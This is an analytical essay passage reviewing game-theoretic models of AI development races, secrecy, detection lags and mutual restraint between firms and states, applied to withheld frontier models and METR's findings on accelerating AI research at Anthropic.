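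Keeping other contenders out of the race entirely usually reduces the risk. If the teams' capabilities are public and spread evenly between 0 and 1, and *e* is 0.5, going from two teams to five raises the average chance of disaster from 42% to 67%. This supports withholding if it stops new competitors from entering, but counts against it if several excluded states respond by starting their own programmes.

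### What secrecy does to the risk

So far each team has known how far ahead or behind it is. Armstrong and colleagues compare this with two other conditions, one in which each team knows only its own capability and one in which teams don't know even their own. They draw capabilities at random between 0 and a maximum, µ. The larger µ is, the more the race depends on capability rather than on cutting corners.

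If two teams know neither their own capability nor their rival's, they both choose a safety level of *s* = µ/(2*e*), up to a maximum of 1. At the level this formula gives, the gain from a small cut in safety, ε, equals the loss. The cut raises a team's chance of winning by ε/µ, and winning instead of losing is worth *e* × *s*. It also adds ε/2 to the team's risk of disaster, because the team already had an even chance of winning.

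If each team knows its own capability, *x*, but not its rival's, it chooses *s* = *x*/(1 + *e*). Strong teams are careful because they expect to win, while weak teams take more risks.

Keeping capabilities private makes a race safer when the teams are strong and closely matched, but more dangerous when the leader is weaker and far ahead. If two teams have an enmity of 0.5 and capabilities of 1.2 and 1.0, the leader chooses a safety level of only 0.4 when capabilities are public, because its lead is 0.2. When they are private, the leader doesn't know that its rival is so close and chooses 0.8. If the capabilities are instead 0.6 and 0.1, a leader who can see the gap of 0.5 takes complete precautions, and one who cannot see it chooses 0.4.

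Averaged over all possible pairs, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Enmity | Maximum capability (µ) | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows its own | Everyone knows both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

Public information is safer than private information when enmity and µ are both low. Armstrong and colleagues' summary, that more information makes the race more dangerous, is therefore too broad, as they acknowledge later in the paper. When µ is large, private information is safer. A reckless winner must then have low capability, which requires both teams to be weak, and the probability of that falls as 1/µ². With public information, the race is dangerous whenever the two teams are close in capability, and the probability of that falls only as 1/µ.

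Complete ignorance is the safest condition in the table, because no team knows that it is weak enough to need to take risks. Armstrong and colleagues thought AI research in 2013 came close to this condition, because organisations knew their own resources but not how hard the problem was. A developer whose model has broken into a simulated company network during testing is no longer in this position.

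The model also assumes that all teams are equally informed, which is usually not the case when a developer withholds an AI system. Anthropic knew much more about Claude Mythos Preview than a foreign government did, and could compare it with published results from open-weight competitors. The formulas do not cover a race in which the leader knows the size of its lead and its rival has to guess.

### How far a small advantage secures victory

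In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the team with the higher score always wins, even if the difference is tiny. Emery-Xu and colleagues replace this with a probability. If one of two states has a score higher by *d*, its chance of winning is

1 / (1 + exp(−*m* × *d*)),

where *m* is the decisiveness of the race, or how far a small advantage secures victory. An advantage of 0.2 gives a 55% chance of winning when *m* is 1, 77% when it is 6 and 98% when it is 20. As *m* grows without limit, the model turns into the older one.

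Low decisiveness makes states more careful, because reducing precautions gains them little. For two equally capable states that know each other's capability, the equilibrium level of precaution is *s* = 2/(*m* × *e*), again capped at 1. At an enmity of 0.5, both take complete precautions if *m* is 4, but choose 0.5 if *m* is 8 and 0.2 if it is 20. In the older model, two equally capable teams take no precautions.

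Decisiveness also changes the effect of secrecy. Emery-Xu and colleagues simulated a race with an enmity of 0.9 and a µ of 1.44. Public information was riskier than private information when decisiveness (*m*) was above 6, and less risky when it was below. With public information, most of the danger comes from near-ties. If the race is decisive, a tiny cut in safety turns a near-certain loss into a near-certain win, so both sides keep cutting. When luck plays a part, the same cut barely changes the odds, so both sides soon stop. With private information, neither side knows whether a small cut would matter, so luck changes their behaviour less, and it also lets weak and careless states win more often.

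The figure of 6 applies only to those settings. In them, Armstrong and colleagues' formulas give almost the same risk for private and public information, about 49%, when the higher score always wins. The extra danger from openness must therefore fade again at very high decisiveness, though it would persist with a larger µ. Knowing nothing about anyone's capability is at least as safe as knowing only one's own, at any level of decisiveness.

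Emery-Xu and colleagues also drop the assumption that only the winner can cause a disaster. A state that loses the race may still have run dangerous tests during it, and each state then gains less from its own precautions because part of the risk depends on the other side. Suppose winner and loser contribute equally to the risk, enmity is 0.9 and neither state knows its own or its rival's capability. Each then chooses a safety level 45% lower than it would if only the winner counted, unless full precautions were worthwhile anyway. The direction of this change matters more than its exact size. In the basic model, a leader far enough ahead removes the danger by being careful, but it cannot do so if the follower can also cause a disaster.

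In these models, whether a developer should reveal what its AI can do depends on the kind of race it is in. If progress depends heavily on luck, showing rivals the true gap should discourage the weaker ones from gambling. In a decisive race between near-equals, the same disclosure could make them rush. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect races to be less decisive in new fields and more decisive when a technology is a new version of an existing one. Frontier AI fits both descriptions to some extent, since developers make each generation partly by scaling up the last and can still be surprised by what it can do.

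### How well historical races fit

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate their results with four cases, including the missile race between the United States and the Soviet Union. In 1957, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". US Air Force analysts believed the Soviet Union was far ahead and could have hundreds of missiles by 1959, so the United States rushed to build its own. In 1961, the United States had 40 intercontinental missiles and learned that the Soviet Union had only four. By 1965, the American total was over 1,000. Emery-Xu and colleagues treat this as a race with private information, in which a state that thought it was behind took risks it might have avoided if it had known the real numbers.

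The Soviet launch of Sputnik, the first satellite, shows how public information can spur a close rival. President Eisenhower had given the American satellite programme low priority, but he sped it up after the launch, and the first American satellite reached orbit four months later. By contrast, South Africa built six nuclear weapons between 1979 and 1990 without setting off a race, because it kept them hidden. Argentina and Brazil could have built nuclear weapons but did not. Emery-Xu and colleagues attribute this to the large, publicly known gap between them and the nuclear powers.

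These cases fit the model loosely. The missile race is good evidence that a false belief about a rival's lead can drive a build-up, but the figures cover only the number of missiles, not how carefully anyone built them. South Africa was not trying to beat anyone to a new invention, and the states that renounced nuclear weapons also received civilian technology and would have faced retaliation if they had cheated. There is only one case for each combination of a large or small gap and public or private information, so other explanations are easy to find.

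The atomic bomb fits the claim about decisiveness better. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet scientists were still publishing important results on fission. By 1942, the estimates had narrowed enough for the US government to forecast when it would have a bomb. The Manhattan Project grew to 0.4% of American GDP by 1944. The physicist Edward Teller had feared that a bomb might ignite the atmosphere, and although his colleagues calculated that this was improbable, some worry remained when the government went ahead with the first test. But the United States had also entered the war, so enmity rose along with decisiveness and we cannot separate their effects. The project also kept taking unnecessary risks after Germany had clearly lost, which a race between two rivals does not explain.

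### When acceleration is a prisoner's dilemma

Armstrong and colleagues assume that somebody will race and ask how carefully they will do it. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, ask when two countries would race at all. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) here means AI that can substitute for people in most economic and military work. In their model, written at the research organisation RAND, each country either develops AGI at a baseline pace or accelerates by putting less effort into reducing risk. Exactly one country gets there first and receives *A*, and the other receives *B*. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the other's chance is *x*, which is below 0.5. If either accelerates, both lose *c* because of the added danger.

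A country that accelerates alone raises its chance of being first by 0.5 − *x*. It gains (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*), but accelerating also reduces its payoff by *c*. If the gain is larger than *c*, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma and both accelerate. If the gain is smaller, they are in a stag hunt, and restraint by both is stable.

If *A* = 10, *B* = 4 and *x* = 0.3, the gain is 1.2. When *c* is 1, each country gets 7 if both show restraint and 6 if both accelerate. A country that accelerates alone gets 7.2, so mutual restraint does not hold. When *c* is 2, a country that accelerates alone gets only 6.2, so neither has a reason to give up the 7 it gets from mutual restraint.

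*B* is what the second country gains from using AGI that the first has built, so it rises if the leader shares the benefits and falls if the leader withholds them. If *c* is 1.5 in the example, restraint is stable because the gain from accelerating is only 1.2. But if the countries expect the winner to withhold so much that *B* drops from 4 to 1, the gain rises to 1.8 and they are in a prisoner's dilemma. A plan to withhold after winning can thus make the race harder to avoid. Credible promises to share could make it easier to avoid, but a state would have to believe them before it knew who would win.

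A race is still possible in this model even when *c* is very large, because once one country accelerates, both bear all of *c*, and the other loses nothing more by accelerating too. Abraham and colleagues recognise that a second accelerating country might well add to the danger, and they list the assumption that it doesn't among those they would change.

They also consider a version in which AGI may take many rounds to arrive and each country earns something from its ordinary AI work in the meantime. If the countries commit to one pace until AGI arrives, those earnings can keep them restrained even when the final prize alone would not. But careful development would have to earn a country more in each round than accelerating while its rival holds back. That might be true for a developer whose cautious products win more customers, but it would not be for a country that expects immediate military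 gains from haste.

### When self-interest favours a pause

The May 2026 model by Roussel and colleagues again includes the size of the lead. In it, two states compete to develop artificial superintelligence. Each either races, accepting a 15% chance of catastrophe if it wins, or pauses and takes complete precautions. A state that pauses moves more slowly but can still win. Winning safely is worth 1, and losing to a rival who avoids catastrophe is worth 1 − *W*, where *W* is the winner's advantage. If there is a catastrophe, each state loses *C*. Luck affects the outcome in the same way as in Emery-Xu and colleagues' model, and the main setting corresponds to a decisiveness of 10.

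The stable outcomes depend on *C* and on the lead. With *W* at 1, so that losing is worth nothing, the formulas give:

| Cost of catastrophe (*C*) | Level states | One state ahead by 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Both race | Both race |
| 3 | Both race, or both pause | Leader pauses, follower races |
| 5 | Both race, or both pause | Both pause |
| 10 | Both pause | Both pause |

When two states are level, a mutual pause becomes stable once *C* passes about 1.6, meaning that a catastrophe is 1.6 times as bad as victory is good. But until *C* reaches about 8.9, each state will pause only if it trusts the other to do so. A lead of 0.2 removes the need for trust. The leader pauses whatever its rival does once *C* reaches about 1.35, because it will probably win anyway. The follower pauses only once *C* reaches about 3.6, because a catastrophe is all it has to lose.

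At intermediate leads, a leader that pauses can lose to a follower that races. With a lead of 0.2, the follower wins about 38% of the time, so the chance of catastrophe is nearly 6%, compared with 15% if both race and zero if both pause. With a lead of 0.5, the chance falls below 0.5%, even though the follower is still racing. This agrees with the older model's result that a long lead reduces the danger.

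A pause becomes easier to reach if the prize is smaller or the outcome less certain. If *W* falls from 1 to 0.7, evenly matched states can sustain a mutual pause at a *C* of 0.8 instead of 1.6. Halving decisiveness to 5 has an even larger effect on states that do not trust each other. They would then pause regardless of what the other side does from a *C* of about 2.2, down from 8.9.

Roussel and colleagues present as new the possibility that a catastrophe is worse than losing, but Armstrong and colleagues' model already allows for it whenever enmity is below 1. On a common payoff scale, enmity equals *W*/(1 + *C*), so a *W* of 1 and a *C* of 3 give an enmity of 0.25. The results differ mainly because Roussel and colleagues give states only two options. At a *C* of 3, neither of two evenly matched states would break a mutual pause by racing outright. If they could choose any safety level,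 each would gain by cutting its precautions slightly, and the other would respond by cutting its own. Under Emery-Xu and colleagues' formula, both would end up at a safety level of 0.8, which is slightly riskier than the race the pause was meant to prevent. Evenly matched states that could choose freely would take complete precautions only if *C* were at least 4.

Roussel and colleagues defend the two options by arguing that governments make coarse decisions. This seems reasonable for a publicly declared moratorium, where outsiders could notice a large training run. It is less convincing for a withheld capability, because a developer can shorten its tests or loosen its safeguards in small steps that nobody outside will see.

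It is unclear whether governments believe that *C* is high enough. Roussel and colleagues argue that concern is rising, citing expert statements, opinion polls, the 2023 declaration on AI risks by 28 countries at Bletchley Park and the safety institutes that governments founded afterwards. These show that officials take the danger seriously, but not that they would give up a military advantage to avoid it. The 15% figure is a judgement based on expert surveys whose answers varied widely. The paper is a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, and two of its authors work for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns to prohibit superintelligence.

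For tools that break into software, *C* may be much lower, because much of the harm falls only on the victim. The case for a pause applies better to the general AI systems from which cyber skills emerge than to the skills themselves.

### What one-shot models leave out

In a static race model, each state chooses its speed only once, so it cannot slow down in response to a rival's restraint or punish a rival for speeding up. Cooperation that does not occur in such a model can therefore emerge in models where rivals respond to each other over time, provided that each side can see what the other is doing. The follower in a static model can also compete only by going faster, whereas a real state might sabotage the leader.

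These models also treat the size of the lead as fixed, so they leave out much of the purpose of withholding. A developer may restrict access to stop others from copying its methods, and a follower may catch up by stealing or imitating them. Abraham and colleagues note that coming second could even be an advantage if the follower can build cheaply on the leader's work. In that case, secrecy protects the leader's incentive to invest, and openness reduces the follower's reason to race.

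Treating each country as a single actor is a further simplification. Anthropic and OpenAI compete with each other as well as with Chinese companies, and an American developer that slows down may lose customers to its American rival long before China overtakes it. Governments also face elections, and Roussel and colleagues mention that a ruling party may make short-term decisions that are bad for the country. A company trying to raise money might do the same.

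States may also disagree about the danger. A state that thinks a catastrophe is unlikely will cut corners sooner, and a more cautious rival will then have to lower its own standards or risk losing. Emery-Xu and colleagues find this effect when a democracy races against an autocracy that is less concerned about disasters. Because the leader's caution depends partly on what the follower believes about the risk, the leader has a reason to share evidence of danger even while it withholds the capability.

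Adding time to a model can reverse the result that a gap makes a race safer. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, models two states whose knowledge grows unpredictably and which can either use a technology at once or wait until they understand it better. If enmity is moderate or the follower is far behind, the follower waits, and a gap is safer than a close race. If enmity is high and the follower is fairly capable, it gambles on an unsafe version because it has no better chance of winning. The risk falls when it catches up, so a short lead over such a rival may be more dangerous than no lead.

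## Hidden capabilities and mutual restraint

Two rivals can restrain each other without a treaty if each can see what the other is doing. Each goes slowly because the other does, and because it expects that speeding up would make the other race.

Mutual restraint is weakest between a breach and the response, because a side that speeds up in secret keeps its advantage until the other finds out. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, the economists Fudenberg and Koh work out how long that delay can be before restraint fails.

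### What makes pacing stable

In the model, two firms develop AI, and each can set its speed at any moment to anything from 0 (a pause) to 1 (racing). A firm's capability is the total of its past progress, so one unit of time is how long a firm needs to add one unit of capability at full speed.

A safety threshold marks the level of capability that safety research and institutions can cope with. It rises at a fixed speed, *g*, whatever the firms do. Pacing means keeping capability level with the threshold. There is no danger as long as the more advanced firm is at or below it. Above it, both firms face a hazard rate, λ, of a disaster that permanently ends their profits. A firm that has passed the threshold cannot remove the danger just by pausing, because its existing capability stays dangerous until the threshold catches up.

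A firm's profit rises with its own capability and falls with its rival's. If those capabilities are *A* and *B*, profit is exp(α*A* − β*B*), with α larger than β so that both firms gain when they advance together. The example below uses these values:

| Symbol | Meaning | Value | What the value implies |
|---|---|---|---|
| α | Effect of a firm's own capability on its profit | 2 | One more unit multiplies profit by 7.4 |
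| β | Effect of the rival's capability | 1 | One more unit for the rival cuts profit by 63% |
| *r* | Discount rate | 3 | Profit one time unit from now counts for 5% as much as profit today |
| *g* | Speed of safety progress | 0.5 | Safety advances half as fast as a racing firm |
| λ | Hazard rate above the threshold | Varies | At 0.7, a 50% chance of disaster within one time unit |

Fudenberg and Koh use the first four values in one of their examples. They let the hazard rise as the firms get further ahead of safety, but a constant hazard makes the calculations simpler.

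Suppose the firms start level with each other and with the threshold, and measure payoffs in multiples of their initial profit. If both pace forever, profits grow at a rate of *g*(α − β) = 0.5 and the firms discount them at 3, so pacing is worth 1/(3 − 0.5) = 0.4. If both race, profits grow at a rate of 1, but the hazard λ adds to the discount rate, so racing is worth 1/(3 + λ − 1) = 1/(2 + λ).

The result depends on where the hazard lies relative to two cutoffs:

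| Hazard rate (λ) | Chance of disaster within one time unit | Which pattern is stable |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | Under 39% | Only racing |
| 0.5 to 1.0 | 39% to 63% | Racing and pacing |
| Above 1.0 | Over 63% | Only pacing |

The lower cutoff is (1 − *g*)(α − β), the extra profit growth that both firms get when they both race instead of both pacing. If the hazard is below this cutoff, both firms do better when they both race than when they both pace, even after accounting for the danger. By racing, either firm can secure at least the value it would get if both raced, whatever its rival does, so neither will agree to pace forever.

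The upper cutoff is (1 − *g*)α, the growth a leading firm gives up if it slows down while its rival keeps racing. If the hazard exceeds this cutoff, the leader prefers to slow down for a while even though its rival will not follow, so permanent racing is no longer stable.

Between the cutoffs, the firms are in something like a stag hunt. Fudenberg and Koh give an example in which the leader is at the safety threshold with a capability of 0.20 and the follower has 0.10. If the leader paces and the follower races, they draw level after 0.2 time units. If the follower then paces too, both are safe from then on. But if the leader expects the follower to keep racing, pacing gains it only a short period of safety and loses it the lead. The leader then races, because racing straight away is worth slightly more to it (0.3448) than pacing until they are level (0.3396).

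A rival's threat to answer a breach by racing is believable in this range because once one side races, the other does best to race too. In the simplest version of the threat, both firms pace until one stops pacing, and then both race forever. Fudenberg and Koh show that this threat sustains pacing whenever both firms prefer pacing together to racing together, even if they don't like or trust each other.

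The terms are demanding for a leader, though. In Fudenberg and Koh's pacing pattern, a firm that is behind always races until it has caught up, while the leader waits. A government that sees its lead as its protection would have to let that lead disappear. A leader already far above the safety threshold does not wait, because pausing would mean a long period of danger and lost growth.

Faster safety progress, greater patience and a higher hazard all make pacing easier to sustain. Evidence of danger can therefore support cooperation. The hazards in the example are very high, but faster safety progress would lower the cutoffs. If safety advanced at 0.9 instead of 0.5, the cutoffs would drop to 0.1 and 0.2, and firms could sustain pacing at risks of roughly 10% to 18% per time unit. They would give up much less by pacing because the safe speed would be close to the fastest one.

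### How long a breach can stay hidden

In the model so far, each firm sees its rival's capability at every moment. Fudenberg and Koh then add a deployment lag, *L*, during which a new capability is hidden, earns nothing and endangers nobody. At the start, both firms have always paced, and each knows that the other has.

A firm that starts racing in secret gains on its rival for *L* units of time. When the rival finds out, it races as well, but it can go no faster than the cheater and never makes up the difference. The cheater keeps a permanent lead of (1 − *g*) × *L*. With a constant hazard and the values above, cheating is worth

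1/(1.5 + λ) − e^(−(1.5 + λ)*L*) × [1/(1.5 + λ) − 1/(2 + λ)].

The first term is what the cheater would get if its rival kept pacing forever. The rest is the cheater's loss from the rival's response, which shrinks as the lag grows because the response comes later. With no lag, the formula reduces to the value of racing together.

At a hazard of 0.7, cheating is worth 0.370 if the rival detects it immediately, less than the 0.4 from pacing. With a detection lag of 0.1 time units, cheating is worth 0.387, so pacing is still better. With a lag of 0.5, it is worth 0.427, and both firms have a reason to cheat. Cheating and pacing are worth the same at the critical lag, *L**, which here is about 0.20 time units.

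| Hazard rate (λ) | Longest lag at which pacing survives (*L**) |
|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | None |
| 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.09 |
| 0.7 | 0.20 |
| 0.8 | 0.35 |
| 0.9 | 0.61 |
| 1.0 or more | No limit |

At a hazard of 1.0, cheating would be worth only 1/2.5 = 0.4 even if the rival never responded, so secrecy cannot make it worthwhile. Below a hazard of 0.5, the firms would race even if they could see everything. Secrecy therefore matters between these two levels, where the danger is serious enough for both firms to want restraint, but not serious enough for either to hold back regardless of what the other did.

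A short lag makes pacing possible but does not guarantee it. Both firms racing is also an equilibrium at any lag, even when the hazard is high. If two firms are level and one expects the other to race, slowing down would reduce its profit without reducing the danger, which depends only on the firm in front.

The critical lag also depends a good deal on the other values. At a hazard of 0.7, halving the discount rate to 1.5 raises the lag from 0.20 to 0.47, because patient firms care more about the race that would follow a breach. Increasing the speed of safety progress from 0.5 to 0.6 instead raises it to 0.55. If a rival's capability does more damage, with β at 1.5 instead of 1, the lag rises to 0.31, because a race would be worse for both firms and the threat of one therefore deters more.

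The example shows how the lag works and which changes lengthen it, but a government can't use it to calculate how many weeks of secrecy are too many. If a racing developer needed a year to add one unit of capability, a lag of 0.20 would be about ten weeks and a lag of 0.61 a little over seven months. But a discount rate of 3 would then mean that the developer almost ignored profits more than a year away, and a hazard of 0.7 would mean an even chance of disaster within the year. Hardly anyone would accept both assumptions. If one unit took ten years, the hazard would be about 7% a year and the critical lag about two years, but capability would grow implausibly slowly.

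### When faster detection makes cooperation harder

In that model, a shorter lag helps whenever it makes a difference. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), a paper from two months earlier, shows that a shorter lag can hurt once each side suspects that the other will never stop.

Here each firm develops at full speed until it stops for good. The danger comes from developing the technology, not from using it, so once both firms have stopped, the risk ends and both keep earning from what they have built. If each firm can immediately see when the other stops, development never goes past the point where a firm would stop if its rival were not developing. A firm that stops there knows its rival will notice and then have no reason to continue developing.

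When detection is delayed, a firm learns that its rival has stopped only after a random time. A firm that has heard nothing can infer little, because its rival may still be racing or may have stopped without the news having arrived yet. The firm that stops first falls behind in the meantime and remains exposed to the danger its rival is creating.

In the main example, α is 0.5, β is 0.25, the hazard is 1 and the discount rate is 0.1. Stopping together is worth 10 to each firm, racing forever is worth 1.18, and stopping alone while the rival keeps racing is worth 0.74. If the firms know that they are both rational, they can always stop together. But if news takes more than 15 time units on average, they can also keep racing until disaster. With faster news, every equilibrium ends with both firms stopping.

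Fudenberg and Koh then suppose that each firm may be a type that never stops, whatever it sees. This divides trust, meaning the probability each firm gives to its rival being rational, into three zones. With an average delay of two time units, the formulas put the boundaries at about 8.7% and 17.4%:

- Below 8.7%, neither firm ever stops, even if both are in fact rational.
- Between 8.7% and 17.4%, rational firms can both stop at once, but they can also both race forever. Neither would stop first on its own.
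- Above 17.4%, stopping first becomes worthwhile if the rival seems too likely to hold out. If each firm thinks the other is as likely as not to be rational, the chance of two rational firms racing forever is at most 4.4%.

These percentages are low because stopping together is worth more than eight times as much as racing. If the reward for stopping together were smaller, the firms would need far more trust.

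Suppose trust is about 8.3% and the two firms have agreed to stop on a set date. Each can keep to the date or continue until it has proof that the other has stopped. The left-hand pair of payoffs in the table is for these two choices, assuming a rational rival keeps to the date. The right-hand pair applies if there is no agreed date and a rational rival will stop only after learning that the other firm has stopped.

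| Average delay | Stop on the date | Wait for proof | Stop first | Never stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 time units | 1.51 | 1.42 | 0.86 | 1.18 |
| 1 time unit | 1.51 | 1.65 | 1.07 | 1.18 |
| 0.5 time units | 1.51 | 1.75 | 1.20 | 1.18 |

When a firm is slow to learn that its rival has stopped, waiting for proof means running the risk of disaster long afterwards, so both firms do better to stop on the agreed date. When the average delay falls to one unit, waiting adds so little risk that it becomes the better choice, but if each firm waits for the other, neither stops. At half a unit, the disadvantage of stopping first is small enough for a firm to accept, because a rational rival will soon find out and stop too.

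At this level of trust, cooperation fails when the average delay is between about 0.56 and 2.3 time units, but is possible at shorter or longer delays. Even with instant detection, the chance of two rational firms racing forever could still be as high as 30%.

A modest improvement in monitoring could therefore do harm between rivals with very little trust, if it encouraged each to wait for proof. This depends on the rivals being able to agree on a date, because faster news only helps if they can't. It also depends on states being unable to resume development once they stop. A state that could resume would risk less by stopping first, and Fudenberg and Koh note that threats to resume could sustain either more racing or earlier restraint.

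### Applying the models to states

Both papers are about firms that maximise profits. Fudenberg and Koh mention competition between the United States and China only in footnotes, as a case their results might also apply to.

Some differences between states and firms make cooperation easier for states. The firms in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* lose only their profits in a disaster, and Fudenberg and Koh point out that pacing would be easier to sustain if players also cared about the harm to society. A government is responsible for a population, so it should take the danger more seriously than a company does.

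Other differences count against it. In these models, a firm that falls behind still earns something and can keep developing, whereas a state may fear that a rival with a large enough lead would stop it from ever catching up. A secret lead would then be worth more to a cheater, and the other side's threat to race once it discovered the lead might not deter anyone, because the race could start too late. The papers also assume a disaster that ruins both sides, which most attacks on software would not do.

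### How far internal models run ahead of public ones

Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues write in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* that developers use their most advanced models internally for weeks or months before a possible release. Claude Mythos Preview was available inside Anthropic for at least six weeks before its announcement in April 2026, so the company had the model by late February. Until the announcement, other governments could only guess at it or rely on leaks.

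The most detailed look inside a developer came from METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that evaluates AI models, which examined Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff between 12 August and 29 October that year. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR learned of three unreleased models, one that finished training in July, one in August or September, and one in September or October. The oldest had existed for at least three months when METR published its findings on 5 November. METR also found an unreleased model from 2022, so the practice is not new.

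Leaving out unreleased models understates how much progress has sped up. Anthropic tracks its models with an index that combines many benchmark scores into one number. The technical report for the released model Haiku 5.5 estimated that progress on this index had been 1.7 times as fast since October 2025 as before. Adding the unreleased models raised the estimate to 1.9 times, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the blogger thezvi, argues that the internal models rule out the possibility, consistent with the public models alone, that Mythos was a single jump and the underlying pace had not changed.

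People close to the field had underestimated the change. METR's team had not expected much acceleration, and thezvi recalls that Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had forecast a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. These researchers follow AI developers closely and can talk to their staff. A foreign intelligence service may have other sources, but it would be unwise to assume it has a clearer view of the developers' most advanced internal systems.

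These numbers are imprecise. Overall, METR estimates that Anthropic's pace of progress roughly doubled, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. The index covers tasks whose results are easy to check, and may exaggerate how much more useful the models have become. Progress may also have been unusually slow in the years METR used for comparison. The evidence, which covers only Anthropic, shows that a gap exists and can hide a change of pace, but not how large the gap is at OpenAI or at any Chinese developer.

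Outsiders can also learn about risks late. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) examined the dangers from models that Anthropic had on 15 July. METR agreed with the company that the risk of catastrophe was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. It published this judgement almost four months later. A rival using that threshold to decide whether to slow down or speed up would have learned that it had possibly been crossed only after two more models had finished training.

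Mutual restraint requires each side to see what the other has in reserve, but at present outsiders probably know less about what Chinese developers have in reserve than about what American developers do. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists past evaluations, including several that METR ran in partnership with Anthropic and OpenAI, and others of DeepSeek and Qwen models that it ran without the developers' involvement. Without a developer's help, an evaluator can test only models the developer has released.

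### Why a hidden lead may grow faster than the models assume

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* treats an internal model as idle until its developer deploys it, but real developers use such models to build the next ones. METR attributes about 80% of Anthropic's recent acceleration to the use of AI. It considers this figure very uncertain but is confident that faster growth in computing power was not the cause.

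Staff told METR that the models mostly work as assistants and that people still direct the research. In informal polls, staff estimated that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive, twice the figure they had given for Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR treats these answers as very weak evidence. One person's gain on a task does not speed up a whole company by the same amount. The doubling in measured progress is much better evidence.

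Even if a hidden capability only doubled a cheater's development speed, it would make secrecy more rewarding. In the model, a cheater at full speed gains on a pacing rival at a rate of 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. At a speed of 2, it would gain at a rate of 1.5, and its secret lead would be three times as long by the time anyone noticed. The rival, without this capability, would then fall further behind even while racing. The critical lag would therefore be shorter than the formula gives.

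Internal use can be dangerous even before deployment, though the model assumes it is not. Maheshwari and colleagues warn that internal use creates risks that rules on external deployment may not address. These risks have two opposite effects on mutual restraint. A developer that races in secret endangers itself sooner, which should discourage racing, but it also endangers a rival that does not know about the danger and so cannot respond.

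### Withholding use and withholding knowledge

A developer can tell others what a model can do without letting them use it, and Fudenberg and Koh's models give no reason to object to that. Suppose a firm reveals each advance immediately but waits to deploy it. A rival would notice a breach at once and start racing, so the cheater would gain nothing from the delay in deployment. At a hazard of 0.7, cheating would be worth 0.370 however long the firm delayed deployment, and pacing would hold.

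A developer undermines mutual restraint when it hides how capable its most advanced internal model is. By this standard, Anthropic weakened the conditions for restraint during the weeks when nobody outside the company was supposed to know about Mythos Preview. Restricting access afterward did not have the same effect, because by then the company had published a long account of the model's abilities and let a government institute test it. A rival could still resent being excluded or fear what the company might do with the model, but it could tell roughly how capable the model was.

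Developers can also withhold a third thing, their methods. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which states that the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the cuts were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, wrote that explaining the causes of the speed-up "risks handing out a roadmap for others to go faster", as quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

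This position is reasonable within the model. A rival needs to know how fast a developer is moving in order to match its restraint, but not how the developer does it. Publishing the method could raise everyone's top speed without speeding up safety research, which would widen the difference between racing and pacing and make restraint harder to sustain.

It is hard to publish the level and keep the method secret. METR found some of the removed material difficult to describe without giving away what Anthropic wanted to protect. It could state its main conclusions freely, but readers cannot check most of the evidence behind them and have to rely on METR's judgement more than METR would like. McCandlish accepts this drawback. An American reader may be willing to trust a nonprofit that takes no payment from the companies it assesses, but a Chinese official deciding whether to hold back a national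 programme has much less reason to.

Legal duties to report may have the same limitation. Maheshwari and colleagues discuss California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act and New York's RAISE Act as frameworks for reporting the risks of internal use. A confidential report to an American authority could improve safety at home, but it would not shorten the lag for a foreign rival. To shorten it, the developer or the government would have to tell the rival at least how capable the system is, in a form the rival could believe.

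Disclosure can also undermine restraint by revealing that a developer is not slowing down. METR's findings appeared less than two months after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called on the industry to slow down, and they showed every rival that his own company was developing its models about twice as fast as a year before. A rival that had held back because it assumed Anthropic was doing the same would now have reason to race. The arrangement is supposed to work this way, because developers are less likely to breach it if they expect rivals to respond by racing. But this means greater openness will help a developer that wants others to hold back only if it is visibly holding back itself.

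## Fear of dominance and preventive action

A rival that knows exactly how capable a withheld system is can still fear what its holder will do with it. Even if the holder sincerely promises to use the system only for protection, the rival has to consider whether the holder will keep that promise once it is much stronger and no longer needs the rival's goodwill.

### Why a promise of protection may not reassure

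In 1983, US President Ronald Reagan launched the Strategic Defense Initiative, a research programme for a shield against nuclear missiles. Soviet leaders feared that a country behind such a shield could attack without retaliation. When Reagan met the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev in Reykjavik in October 1986, he offered to share the technology once it worked. According to the published records, Gorbachev replied that he could not take the offer seriously, because the United States would not even share oil-drilling equipment or dairy machinery with his country. The two leaders came close to agreeing on deep cuts in nuclear weapons, but the talks failed because Gorbachev insisted on confining the programme to laboratories and Reagan refused.

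Reagan may well have been sincere in offering to share the shield, but a later president would have had to hand it over, at a time when the United States was safe from Soviet missiles and had little to gain by sharing. Gorbachev wanted a limit that would take effect while each country could still destroy the other.

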